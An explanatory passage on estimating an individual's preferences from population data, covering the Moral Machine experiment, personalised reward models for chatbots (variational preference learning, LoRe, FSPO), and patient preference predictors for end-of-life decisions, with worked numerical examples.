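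Either belief can be a stereotype. An observer who thinks teenagers are impulsive and pensioners are disciplined may interpret choosing a doughnut as a lapse if a teenager does it, but as a real preference if a pensioner does.

Some designs for AI systems already include a general description of how people decide. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a robot could assume that a person sometimes follows habits that reflect social norms and otherwise plans ahead imperfectly. This is a simple example, not a model estimated from data. A robot that used it would need to know how often each person acts out of habit, and it might not be able to infer that from behaviour alone.

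An observer would probably learn more by asking Alice where she had wanted to eat than by watching another hundred trips. But an observer who thinks that people like her make excuses might not believe her answer.

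## The Moral Machine: a population's judgments as the starting point for one person's

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the site collected 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor answers only a few questions, so *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses other visitors' answers to help estimate what one visitor values.

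In one dilemma, a car can either stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, two adults and a child. A session has 13 dilemmas, one random and two on each of six characteristics: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. The dilemmas also vary in whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether the group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

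Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones, so visitors who had to choose between the two spared the young about three times in four.

### Eighteen weights for each person

Kim and colleagues break the site's twenty characters and the circumstances of the accident into 18 features, such as young, old, doctor, criminal, passenger and crossing illegally. Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and these weights determine how much they value an outcome:

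value of an outcome = sum of (weight × number of times the feature occurs in the outcome)

The Luce-Shepard rule from the lunch example then turns the values of the two outcomes into a chance of swerving.

Suppose the car can swerve to save a boy or stay on course and save an old man. A respondent has weights of 0.8 for young, −0.4 for old and −0.2 for making the car swerve. Both characters are human and male, so the weights for those traits cancel out. Swerving is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and staying is worth −0.4. The difference is 1, which gives a 73% chance that the respondent swerves.

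As in the coupon model, each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the group mean. Its covariance matrix gives the variance of each weight and shows which weights tend to be high or low together. In Kim and colleagues' example, if people who care more than average about infants also tend to care more about pregnant women, a person's judgment about infants is also evidence of how much they care about pregnant women.

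Suppose the weights for infancy and pregnancy each have a group mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Before a respondent answers any questions, the model predicts a 70% chance that they will spare a baby when the sides are otherwise equal, and the same chance for a pregnant woman. The table shows how one judgment about a baby changes the estimates.

| Respondent's choice | Estimated weight for infancy | Estimated weight for pregnancy | Pregnancy weight if the two were uncorrelated |
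|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spares the baby | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Sacrifices the baby | 0.41 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Sacrificing the baby changes the estimates more because the model had given that choice a low probability. It also lowers the predicted chance that this respondent will spare a pregnant woman, from 70% to 61%, although he has not yet judged a dilemma that includes one.

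Grundy's stereotypes also grouped traits that tend to occur together, but Elaine Rich chose the groupings by guesswork. Kim and colleagues estimate the correlations from people's answers. These estimates can still be poor, because 18 weights have 153 correlations between them. In an illustration with 99 Danish respondents, Kim and colleagues used 1,287 yes-or-no answers to estimate the correlations, the means, the variances and each person's weights.

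### Predicting the last five answers

To test the model, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had completed a session. They fitted the model to each person's first eight judgments and predicted the other five. They repeated this with samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, and compared the model with three simpler ones.

| Model | What the weights are for | Whose weights | Learns from other respondents? | Correlated weights? |
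|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Individual characters and circumstances | One set for everybody | Yes | No |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 features | One set for everybody | Yes | No |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 features | A separate set for each person | No | No |
| Hierarchical model | 18 features | A separate set for each person | Yes | Yes |

Predictions from the hierarchical model and the first two benchmarks became more accurate as the samples grew. Benchmark 3 did not improve because it treats each person as unrelated to the others, so data from 127 more respondents do not improve its predictions about the first respondent.

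Kim and colleagues compare the models to measure what each part contributes. The gap between benchmarks 1 and 2 shows the gain from describing characters by their features. For example, choices involving a girl and choices involving a boy both provide evidence about the weight for youth. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmark 2 and the hierarchical model to giving people individual weights, and the gap between benchmark 3 and the hierarchical model to learning from the group.

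The last two comparisons are harder to interpret than the first because the hierarchical model also adds correlations between values. These correlations could account for some of its advantage over benchmark 2. A model with individual weights and a group mean but no correlations would have isolated their effect.

### How much eight answers can show

Eight yes-or-no answers cannot determine 18 weights. Even if each answer showed exactly how much more a respondent valued one side than the other, there would be eight equations with 18 unknowns. The real answers show only which side the respondent preferred, and some features may not come up. If none of the eight dilemmas includes a doctor, the estimated weight for doctors comes entirely from the group mean and correlations with other weights.

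Much of the predictive accuracy therefore comes from the prior, which can predict well without any information about the individual. If three-quarters of people spare the young, predicting that each person will do so is right three-quarters of the time.

In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) tested how well a group's answers predict an individual's. They simulated respondents whose weights were roughly based on Kim and colleagues' Danish estimates, and trained a neural network on up to 2,000 of them. The network learned one rule for the whole population. Briefly retraining it on eight of a person's own answers did not significantly improve its predictions for that person. This may be partly because a few rounds of retraining are a crude way to use eight answers.

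They also fitted a model to each simulated person's answers alone, with no prior, and it always did worse than the hierarchical model, even when the population's weights were strongly skewed and the hierarchical model wrongly assumed a normal distribution. For these skewed populations, the neural network did better than the hierarchical model, although the network used no information about the individual. The researchers gave the hierarchical model the population's exact mean and covariance, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, where it would have to estimate them.

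Response times could make each answer more informative. Kim and colleagues found that 1,727 American respondents generally took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted chance of swerving was near 50%. A quick answer may therefore mean that the respondent sees a large difference between the two sides. Kim and colleagues suggest adding response times to the model, but they did not use them in the prediction test.

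### Pooling people and labelling them

Kim and colleagues say that a group in their model could be a country, a culture or a region, but in the prediction test they treated each sample of respondents as one group, regardless of country. The model's gain over benchmark 3 came from *pooling*, or using other people's answers to form a prior. This gain is evidence for a population prior, but it does not show whether knowing someone's nationality would help.

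The Danish illustration shows that the model can estimate a Danish average, but Kim and colleagues did not check whether this average predicts a Dane's answers better than the average of 99 people from anywhere.

To test the value of labels, researchers would need to predict each person's last five answers twice, once with a prior from all respondents and once with a prior from the person's own country. Any improvement with the country prior would be the gain from the label. The label could also make predictions worse, because dividing 128 people among 30 countries leaves about four in each. Adding a level to the model that shrinks each country's mean towards the world mean would reduce this problem.

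A label can also be correct without improving a single yes-or-no prediction. Suppose 76% of respondents in one country spare the young and 62% do in another. The best guess for anyone in either country is that they will spare the young. With equal numbers from each country, this guess is right 69% of the time, whether or not the forecaster knows the country. If the second figure were 40%, the best guess would differ between the countries, and the label would raise accuracy from 58% to 68%. In the first case, the label still gives more accurate probabilities, which matters if the forecaster has to say how likely the guess is to be right.

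### Demographic and national differences

Awad and colleagues examined how preferences varied with personal characteristics among 492,921 people who had reported their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, but did not predict individual answers. No characteristic changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, on the scale where the preference for the young was 0.49. Men's preference for sparing women, for example, was 0.06 weaker than women's. When the researchers split respondents into two groups by each characteristic, both groups always leaned the same way.

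A demographic label would therefore rarely change the best guess in a dilemma that depends on only one of these preferences. It could matter more when preferences compete, as when the car must hit either one child or two adults. Combinations of labels might also predict more than each label does alone.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues compared the average preferences of 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, and found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. But the clusters don't show how much people within each country disagree.

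The project's website can make the differences between these averages look greater than they are. It gives 0.00 to the country with the weakest preference of the 117 it ranks and 1.00 to the country with the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses these scores as a standard for robots controlled by language models. On sparing more people over fewer, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score means that it ranks last, but Japanese respondents may still usually spare the larger group. A designer who took the zero as a description of the Japanese would make the same mistake as the outsider who offers liquorice to everybody from the harbour town.

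*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, includes answers to three classic trolley dilemmas from 19,720 volunteers, grouped by country, sex, age, education, politics and religion. These data could show how well such labels predict an individual's first answer, but three questions are too few to show how quickly a person's own answers make the labels unnecessary.

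### Asking people about their principles

A person's own statements can also improve the prior. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) rebuilt Kim and colleagues' model using data from a German laboratory study. In 24 test scenarios, participants drove a car in virtual reality and had to choose which of two lanes to drive into. The obstacles were male figures of different ages, and sometimes the participants themselves were at risk. Of the 216 participants, 201 finished.

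The model predicted 82% of decisions correctly. Accuracy improved when Sivill used a prior that let people differ more from the group average, and it was highest when she relaxed the assumption that values are only weakly correlated. Her results suggest that, at least for these data, the original settings pulled the estimates for individuals too close to the group average.

Participants had also rated general principles, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others, on a scale from one to seven. Sivill set the mean of each person's prior halfway between the group average and that person's own ratings. This raised accuracy to 85.5%, removing about a fifth of the errors, but the result varied a lot with the data she used for testing.

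However, participants rated the principles after driving. Someone who had just swerved to save himself may have rated self-protection highly to be consistent. In that case, the ratings would partly reflect the choices the model was trying to predict. Having half of the participants rate the principles before driving would have shown how much the order affected the ratings.

### Who answered, and what they could say

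Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of their countries. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) describes survey data from 463,675 visitors, who were mostly under 30 and included more men than women. A prior estimated from these visitors could be wrong about a retired woman even if the model predicts other visitors well. Awad and colleagues point out in the site's favour that countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to the American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This makes it less likely that the national averages are just noise, but it does not show that any one visitor's answers are reliable.

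Sivill worries that visitors may have treated the site as a game or become bored. Some of the data are strange. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports a dilemma in which over 99% of 649 people let the car kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. Both a simple choice model and a neural network trained on millions of other decisions predicted the opposite, so the researchers think these answers were probably noise.

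Agrawal and colleagues also found patterns that a sum of fixed weights misses. One concerned the age at which people hold others responsible for their actions. In Kim and colleagues' model, crossing illegally lowers a character's value by the same amount whether the character is a child or an adult. This model is wrong for a respondent who blames only adults, and collecting more answers will not correct it.

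The dilemmas are unlike real accidents. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the site specifies with certainty who will die and who each character is, while a real car would have to estimate both. Visitors must also choose a group to sacrifice, so someone who thinks a car should ignore age still has to choose between a child and a pensioner, and the model may infer a preference about age from the answer. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) used a revised format and concluded that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the site's trolley-style choices.

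Even a perfect prediction of someone's answer would not settle what a car should do. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) combines the preferences of 1,303,778 voters, with about 14 comparisons from each, to reach a collective decision. Kim (a different Kim), Donaldson and Hooker object to using such preferences as a guide to ethics, arguing in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) that facts about what people prefer cannot by themselves establish what is right. They note that the Moral Machine left race out of its scenarios. Including it could have taught a model some respondents' racial prejudice, so leaving it out was an ethical decision that the site's designers had to make without help from the data.

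## Reward models that adapt to one person

Researchers chose the 18 features that describe each dilemma in the Moral Machine model. Nobody can list the features of every answer a chatbot might give, so AI companies train a neural network, called a *reward model*, to score answers. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The companies fit the reward model to these choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly without drifting too far from how it wrote before. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

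### One reward for every rater

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the Luce-Shepard rule for two options:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B. If they are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring A. The chance rises to 73% if r_A is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference is log(80/20), or 1.39.

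This treats the other 20 raters as if they had made random errors, but they may want something else. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is. In the paper's example, an AI assistant helps American school students apply to university. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families.

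Suppose 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units on average. But if every student picks the answer they prefer, 80% of the choices go against the grant, and the answer without it gets the higher reward. This would be true even if the grant were worth 2,000 units to the students who need it, because the comparisons show which answer people prefer but not by how much. If their choices were noisy in the way Bradley-Terry assumes, the share in favour of the grant would rise to 42%, still a minority.

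The reward model correctly predicts that one student in five wants to hear about the grant, but a chatbot that maximises the reward doesn't mention it to any student.

With more than two answers, the majority's favorite does not always win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each alternative. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers best, then medium, then long, and 40% like medium best, then long, then short. Short answers score 60%, medium ones 70% and long ones 20%, so the chatbot learns to write medium answers although most raters prefer short ones. That may be a reasonable compromise, but it gives the majority a reason to lie, because short answers would win if those raters claimed to like medium ones least.

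Siththaranjan and colleagues' method predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A developer can use a wide range as a sign that raters disagree, but the range is the same for every user. To estimate what one person wants, a model needs data that identify which comparisons came from the same person.

### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each user by a *hidden variable*, a list of numbers with no labels. They train two networks together. The first, the encoder, reads a few of a user's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution over the possible values of the hidden variable. The second reads an answer together with a value drawn from that distribution, and predicts how much this user would like the answer. Training maximises:

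log-probability of the user's choices − β × (divergence of the encoder's output from the prior)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the prior is a normal distribution for the whole population. A larger β pulls each user's estimate more strongly towards this prior. Both networks learn from the whole population's data, and only the value of the hidden variable is specific to the individual. The encoder can estimate that value for a new user without further training.

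Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because no large dataset of comparisons from people with diverse opinions existed. They started with answers that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. Each simulated user was assigned one of these qualities and always preferred the answer that scored higher on it. With two types of user and eight comparisons per user, the method predicted 75% of choices correctly using the small language model GPT-2, compared with 50% for a single reward model. With four types and between two and eight comparisons, it predicted 61% correctly, compared with 53%.

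These gains look larger than they would be in ordinary use. In the test with two types, the researchers kept only the pairs of answers on which the users disagreed, about 4,000 out of 64,000. When two equally common types always disagree, a single reward can't do better than 50%. A gain of 25 points on one pair in sixteen would come to about 1.6 points overall if the method did no better on the rest. In another test, where all the users cared only about honesty, the two approaches scored almost the same, at 77.2% and 77.0%.

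The researchers also set β to zero in the tests with GPT-4's scores, so nothing in the training objective pulled the estimates of users towards the prior. The model's general information about people came from the two networks.

### When the model ignores the user

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that variational preference learning can stop personalising. They trained it on simulated users of the same four types, with two newer language models and three values of β. In all six cases, the encoder ended up giving every user the same output. The method then predicted 57% of choices correctly, the same as a single reward for all users.

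There are two likely reasons the model predicts the same average preferences for everyone. The reward network can predict many choices from the text of the answers alone, so the hidden variable adds little, especially when the comparisons are noisy. The penalty in the formula also falls to zero if the encoder outputs the prior for everyone.

Kim and Kim test for this problem by inventing, for a given user, a second user who makes the opposite choice in every comparison. The encoder should give the two users very different values of the hidden variable, and has failed if it gives them the same value. To fix this, they train the encoder to give opposite users opposite values and use a more flexible distribution for the hidden variable. These changes raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points with four types of user, but by only about 1 point with two.

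A hidden variable can also differ between users without improving predictions much. In one of the tests with two types, 88% of the variable's dimensions varied from user to user, but accuracy was 62.4%, versus 62.3% for a single reward. A developer therefore needs to check both whether the encoder distinguishes users and whether this improves predictions.

### Low-rank reward models

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler design. They learn a small set of reward functions from everyone and give each user a weight for each function:

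reward for user i = w_i1 × R_1 + w_i2 × R_2 + … + w_iB × R_B

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For a new user, the model keeps the shared functions fixed and finds the weights that best explain the user's comparisons. These weights are similar to the moral weights in the Moral Machine model, except that the system learns the features.

Suppose the first of two shared functions gives a detailed answer 2 points more than a short one, and the second gives it 2 points less. For a user with a weight of 0.25 on the first and 0.75 on the second, the difference is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1, so the user should choose the detailed answer 27% of the time.

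LoRe uses the population to determine which preferences are possible, but not which are common, because its formula for fitting a new user's weights has no prior over them. If the user's first choice is a detailed answer, the best-fitting weight on detail is 1, and the model predicts that the user will choose detail 88% of the time. With a uniform prior over the weights, it would predict 62%.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated users and on two groups of real people. One group consisted of workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The other came from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to language models and rated their answers. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly for people not in the training data.

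| New users | Comparisons from each | One reward for all | Variational preference learning | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated users with very diverse preferences | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| 20 Reddit raters (100 comparisons from each training rater) | 50 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| The same, with 150 from each training rater | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| 643 PRISM participants | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

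The first row favours LoRe, because Bose and colleagues created those users by mixing ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The results for real people are better evidence. Four comparisons raised accuracy by 10 points in PRISM, whereas 50 raised it by 2 to 6 points for the Reddit raters. People may agree more about summaries than about the topics in PRISM. With only 20 new Reddit raters, the result could also depend a lot on who they were.

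Raters who contribute the most comparisons can dominate training. Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a set of teaching slides, recommends giving people equal weight to prevent this. LoRe does so by averaging each person's errors, then combining those averages.

A reward model only scores answers, so a developer still needs a way to use one person's reward model to shape the answers that person gets. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes several options. Training a separate chatbot for each user is expensive. A cheaper option is to have one shared chatbot write several answers and pick the one that the user's reward model scores highest.

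### Learning from invented users

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) invented users to make up for the shortage of real data. Their method, few-shot preference optimization, puts a user's comparisons into a language model's prompt and trains the model to predict that user's next choice. After training on many users, the model can adapt to a new one from the prompt alone. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user, then uses it to write an answer.

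For general questions, Singh and colleagues created 1,500 users from combinations of age, location and gender, with 30 users for each combination. Language models wrote the descriptions, questions and answers, and chose which answers each user would prefer. The researchers wanted the answers to reflect different points of view. For a question about learning to cook, they suggest that a YouTube video may suit a younger person, while a recipe book or a cooking class may suit an older one.

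Elaine Rich based Grundy's stereotypes on her intuitions, and a language model generated these stereotypes. If a real user prefers the recipe book, the trained model may infer that she is older and give her other answers that the invented older users liked. Jeoung and colleagues found that language models exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and they may do the same with age or nationality. Comparing the invented users' preferences with surveys would show whether the gaps between groups are realistic.

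One step in the process probably weakens the stereotypes. When a description left it unclear which answer a user would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to match. A user with no stated diet might become a vegan, whatever her age. But this step also made the users unusually consistent. GPT-4o's judgments about what a user would prefer were about as uncertain as a 66–34 split before the step and closer to 97–3 after it. A model trained on such consistent users may infer too much from a real person's first few choices.

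In tests with simulated users, GPT-4o preferred the personalised answers to those of the original model 82.6% of the time. However, IPO, the general training method that this version builds on, reached 72.4% on its own. Variational preference learning reached 67.3%.

Singh and colleagues also tried their model on 50 real people, recruited online in equal numbers by gender and continent. Each participant first made some comparisons, then chose between a personalised answer and another answer for 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised answer 68% of the time when the other answer came from the original model, and 72% of the time when it came from a model trained on a variety of viewpoints.

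This is good evidence that people liked the answers, but not that the answers suited them individually. The training could have made the model's answers better for everyone, as IPO seems to have done for the simulated users. The researchers could have checked this by also showing participants answers written for somebody else. If people had liked those just as much, using their own comparisons would have made no difference.

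### How much testing involves real people

Simulated users are still common in this research. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its method on three sets of simulated users, including the two that Poddar and colleagues used. In its tests, one rival method, which summarises each user's preferences in words, was right only 51% to 59% of the time. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses real people, but they come from PRISM and the 40 Reddit raters, the same two sources that LoRe uses.

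Suitable data are hard to find because the same person has to make several comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could compare its method with six personalised reward models on only one of its families of benchmarks, because in the others each request came from a different user, whose history contained no labelled preferences.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict people's ratings of personalised answers. The predictions correlated at only about 0.3 with the ratings, partly because even trained raters agreed only moderately about how well an answer suited somebody else. The paper concludes that, ideally, users should judge the answers themselves.

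### What too few comparisons do to a minority

Personalisation should help students who need the Pell Grant, but a few comparisons may not be enough to identify them. Suppose a fifth of users are low-income students, who choose the answer with more information about financial aid in 70% of comparisons, and the rest are well-off students, who choose it in 30%. A model given these figures applies Bayes' rule to each student's choices and treats the student as a member of the more probable group.

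| Comparisons from each student | Low-income students treated as well off | Well-off students treated as low-income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 4 | 35% | 8% |
| 8 | 19% | 6% |
| 16 | 7% | 3% |

One choice in favour of financial aid raises the probability that a student has a low income from 20% to only 37%, so the model still classifies every student as well off. After four comparisons, it classifies 86% of students correctly but misses more than a third of those who need the grant. Even though the prior is accurate, the errors fall mostly on the low-income minority, which a developer who looks only at overall accuracy would not notice.

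The assistant could avoid most of the harm by weighing how bad each mistake would be. If the grant is worth 20 units to a student who needs it and mentioning it to anyone else does 1 unit of harm, the assistant should mention it whenever the probability of need is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. So it should tell every student about the grant before seeing any comparisons. But it can't learn these values from the comparisons, so somebody has to supply them.

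Better questions also help. A comparison on which everyone agrees reveals little about a user, just as Squirrel's choice of red discs revealed little when the box held only red discs. Poddar and colleagues' method can choose the comparisons that should reveal most about the hidden variable. In simulated robot tasks, it performed as well with half as many questions.

### People unlike the training raters

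A new user may also want something that hardly anyone in the training data wanted. In PRISM, variational preference learning predicted 64.6% of choices by people whose other comparisons were in the training data, but only 58.2% for new people. A single reward for everyone predicted 61.0% for new people, so personalising made predictions worse for them. LoRe scored 71.0% for both groups. However, Bose and colleagues split the participants at random, so the new people were similar on the whole to those in the training data.

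*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) includes a harder test on simulated users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. Variational preference learning predicted these users' choices less accurately than the paper's own methods.

LoRe has a limit that more comparisons can't remove. Suppose all the shared functions give flattering answers a higher reward than plain ones. Because the weights can't be negative, LoRe then predicts that every user prefers flattery. Someone who hates it could reject a hundred flattering answers, and LoRe would still predict that they prefer the next one. Adding people who dislike flattery to the training data could solve this, but only if the developer knows they are missing.

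The problem can also grow over time. In an example from Stanford's slides, an AI assistant that helps academics write peer reviews learns mostly from senior reviewers, who write a lot. Junior reviewers find it less useful, so they use it less and provide even less data. In the slides' simple model, a 10% initial advantage for one group grows to 40% after 15 rounds. These numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is the same as in Bai, Fiske and Griffiths' simulations, where agents learned little about the groups they had stopped choosing.

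## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

Doctors can't ask a patient in a coma to choose between options, whereas a chatbot that misjudges its user can offer another pair of answers and learn from the choice. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose brain went without oxygen during a cardiac arrest. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and dependent on tube feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

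Most American states let a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, decide for an incapacitated patient. The surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as *substituted judgment*. Many people never write an *advance directive*, a document that records their wishes beforehand, and no directive covers every situation. Surrogates therefore have to guess from a few remarks they remember and from what they think people like the patient tend to want.

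### How often relatives are right

Researchers can test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes by studying patients who are still able to decide. They ask a patient, for example, whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if a stroke had left her in a coma, and ask her surrogate to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

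Talking about treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate in these studies, but other evidence suggests that it can. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares studies that include conditions such as permanent confusion, with a median accuracy of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. A 1997 study of 60 pairs found the same for surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher. Both studies were small, and pairs who discuss death may also know each other better in other ways.

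### One answer for everybody

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that uses a population prior and no information about the individual. They concluded from opinion surveys that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuse it. They applied this rule to every patient in the scenarios with suitable data. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates, who had often known the patient for decades, were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

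Two methods can be equally accurate but differ greatly in which patients receive the wrong treatment. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that refuses treatment for everyone in this situation would be right for that 75% and wrong for everyone else. Surrogates who were right 75% of the time, whatever the patient wanted, would be equally accurate overall, but most patients in the minority would get what they wanted.

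Doctors could also combine the two sources. Suppose a daughter says her father would want to stay alive in such a coma, and that surrogates are right 68% of the time whichever option a patient prefers. By Bayes' rule, her statement raises the probability that he would want treatment from 25% to 41%, so he would still probably refuse it. If he had told her so explicitly, and such reports are right 90% of the time, the probability would be 75%. Doctors should therefore ask whether he told her this or she is inferring it.

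Even a 41% chance that the father would want treatment could justify continuing it, because one mistake may be worse than the other, as with the Pell Grant. If letting him die against his wishes is one and a half times as bad as keeping him alive against them, continuing treatment has the lower expected harm.

### The Patient Preference Predictor

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed a more detailed tool, the Patient Preference Predictor. A representative sample of adults would answer 110 to 130 questions. Most would be about the respondents, including their age, sex, religion, health, attitude to death and experience of intensive care. Respondents would also say whether they would want treatment in 10 to 20 scenarios. Each scenario would specify how impaired the respondent was, how burdensome the treatment was, and how likely and lasting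 each outcome would be.

A statistical model would then relate people's characteristics to their answers. For example, it would estimate the probability that a 57-year-old college-educated woman would want treatment if she were unconscious after a head injury and had less than a 1% chance of recovering her ability to reason and communicate. Surrogates and doctors would use this estimate when they knew neither what she wanted nor which option was medically best.

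Rid and Wendler expected the predictor to be more accurate than surrogates because two studies had found that average preferences already predicted patients' answers as well as surrogates did, and individual characteristics should add information. This expectation is reasonable, but knowing a patient's characteristics can make the predicted probabilities more accurate without changing which answer is most likely, as with nationality in the Moral Machine.

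People who avoid thinking about incapacity are unlikely to leave instructions, and they may also be unlikely to answer the survey. The predictor could then have the least data on the people most likely to need it. The predictor would also depend on surrogates to describe the patient, so a religious son who overestimates his mother's faith would pass his mistake on to it.

Medical records can also misrepresent patients' preferences. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this to cultural differences and historical mistrust. A patient may refuse to sign one because she fears that doctors will neglect her, even if she would not want resuscitation in a hopeless case. A model that treats every missing order as a wish for resuscitation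 uses the wrong choice model, and more data from patients like her would only make it more confident.

### The Swiss prototype

Starke, Schopp and colleagues published the first machine-learning version of Rid and Wendler's proposal eleven years later, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Their models used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency attempt to restart a stopped heart. The best mean accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

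Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode by an AI researcher and an emergency physician, describes three models for predicting end-of-life wishes. The first used demographic information, the second added health and medical history, and the third added personality and values, such as how much someone cared about not being a burden or not dying alone. The hosts put the first model's accuracy above 60% and the third's above 70%. Partners of about 800 participants predicted correctly about 58% of the time.

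According to the podcast, demographic details such as age and sex influenced the predictions most, but the model that included values did best. Age can be the most useful single input even when many weaker ones together add several points of accuracy.

Many partners answered "I don't know", and if the study counted these answers as errors, the 58% understates how often partners with an opinion were right. The best model's improvement over predicting that everyone wanted CPR also depends on how many participants did. If 65% did, the improvement was less than six points.

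### A language model trained on one patient

Earp and colleagues (2024) propose replacing group data with the patient's own words. Developers would *fine-tune* a language model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of texts so that its output reflects them. The texts could include health records, questionnaires, emails, blog posts, social media activity and purchase histories. Surrogates and doctors could then ask the model what the patient would want. For S, it might predict that she would want tube feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not. It would also estimate how certain she was and how much she would want her family involved.

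Nobody had tested this design by the time of the team's review, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). The team bases its optimism partly on the Swiss prototype and partly on language models that were built from interviews and have predicted people's answers to general surveys.

Even a personalised model has a prior, because it learned from other people's writing before it was trained on the patient's. Starke and Jox warn that it could default to the views most common in that earlier data. This would be shrinkage towards an average that nobody had measured. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control how strongly fine-tuning affects the model. Their earlier paper suggests, for example, training for more rounds on medical records than on shopping histories. Choosing the number of rounds by intuition would repeat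 a weakness of Grundy, whose confidence ratings were guesses, so developers would need to test different settings on people who can still say what they want.

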